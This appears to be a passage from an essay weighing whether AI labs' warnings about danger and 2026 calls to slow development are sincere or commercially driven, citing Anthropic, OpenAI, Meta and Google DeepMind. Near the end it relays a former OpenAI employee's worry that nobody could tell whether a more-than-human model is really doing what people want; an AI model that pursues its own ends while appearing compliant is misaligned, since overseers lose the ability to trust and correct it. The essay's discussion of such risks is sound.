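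Candour about faults probably helps Anthropic commercially, since its customers are mostly businesses, which may prefer a supplier that admits to them. A sceptic can object to this motive, but it is a reason to tell the truth. Similarly, a carmaker that sells cars on their safety has a reason to make them safe, provided that somebody independent runs the crash tests. AI has few equivalent tests, so buyers often have to rely on the lab's own account.

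Meta is a problem for the theory that labs talk about danger because it helps them sell AI, since for years Meta played the danger down. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, dismissed the idea that AI threatened humanity's survival as "complete B.S.", and Meta let people download its models. This also suited its business. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in 2024 that selling access to AI models was not how Meta made money, so it lost little by giving them away and could weaken competitors that charged. In July 2025, when he was spending heavily to catch up with those competitors, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released.

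Critics can find a commercial motive both for alarm at Anthropic and for reassurance at Meta, so pointing to a motive doesn't show which of these opposing claims is true.

Google DeepMind fits the theory badly for another reason. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the same 2023 statement on extinction as Altman, but Google funds his research largely from advertising and doesn't need to impress investors before going public. *El País*'s interview with Hassabis, which Primicias reprinted, is by Manuel G. Pascual, so it isn't evidence of Pérez Colomé's opinion. Hassabis may be entirely sincere about the danger, but Google's hurry to release models shows its commercial motive more clearly. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing a safety report, and 60 British members of parliament later accused it of breaking a commitment it had made at an international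 summit.

### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Altman and Amodei both called for slower AI development. By then their companies had a lot of money at stake. At the end of August, Ara's *The AI's assault on the stock market* (2026) had reported that Anthropic was expected to go public that autumn, and that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had told employees OpenAI would follow in 2027 or sooner.

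Altman's warnings began in the first days of the month, at a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina. He told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". "Take our word for it", he added, before saying that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". OpenAI was expected to release one of them, Astra, within days. The interview was therefore both a warning and advance notice of a product, and Altman gave listeners no way to separate the two.

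Within two weeks the Spanish radio station Onda Cero was asking whether the warnings pointed to a real danger or were a manoeuvre to gain control of AI. In an interview there, Julio Gonzalo, a professor at Spain's distance-learning university, UNED, said that there was a race to achieve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Portillo, 2026, *Un experto en IA explica en Onda Cero el objetivo*). On the warnings, Trump had already spoken of a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only control AI needed was a strong and intelligent president like him.

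The best illustration of the cynical reading came on 17 September, when elDiario.es published *Anthropic, el gigante que propone frenar la IA, desembarca en España* (2026), a story from the news agency Europa Press. Its headline reported that the giant that proposes slowing AI was arriving in Spain because of "strong demand". Anthropic said that Spaniards used Claude 2.7 times as much as expected for the country's population. That is less impressive than it sounds, since any fairly rich country with good internet access would probably have a larger share of usage than of the world's population.

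A company could sincerely want to slow the training of more powerful models while opening offices and selling what it already has. A better argument for the cynical reading is that a general slowdown favours whoever is ahead. If every lab had stopped training more powerful models in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI would have kept their customers and their lead, and new competitors would have found it harder to catch up. Either company could have slowed down alone without anyone's permission, but OpenAI was about to release Astra.

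Altman and Amodei could sincerely want AI development to slow down even while their labs keep racing. Suppose that two labs would both rather develop AI slowly than race, but each fears losing everything if it slows down and the other doesn't. Each will then race whatever the other does, even though both dislike the result. An agreement that binds them both would solve this, but a lab that wants one has to ask for it in public while it carries on racing. Altman and Amodei's behaviour is therefore consistent with sincerity, though insincere people would be expected to behave the same way.

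There is some evidence that the two men are sincere. Investors buy shares in a young company mainly because they expect it to grow fast, so asking the whole industry to slow down is an unlikely way to attract them. The request also annoyed a president who had already cancelled Anthropic's contracts once that year. But a vague request commits them to much less than a specific one. They would be more convincing if they supported a limit that an outsider could enforce and that would delay one of their own products.

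Some former lab employees complicate this disagreement because they believe both that AI is dangerous and that profit drives the labs. One of them, Wainwright, who used to work at OpenAI, told Primicias in *Cambiará el mundo* that the incentives behind the company's everyday actions are almost entirely about profit. He also worries that nobody will be able to tell whether a model more intelligent than people is really doing what they want. He thinks the commercial motive makes the danger worse, because a company in a hurry to earn money is less likely to control it.

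David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI fits the same pattern. Perfil's *Renunció un referente de seguridad de OpenAI y cuestionó el rumbo* (Argentina, 3 October 2026) reports that he had worked there for three and a half years and was in charge of its reports on the risks of its most advanced models. He warned that the industry had to change its approach to safety as its systems became more capable. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson had no product to promote by leaving, and his job had given him a better view of the risks than almost anyone outside the company had. His warning supports Altman's claim that the new models are dangerous but counts against OpenAI's claim that it has the danger under control.
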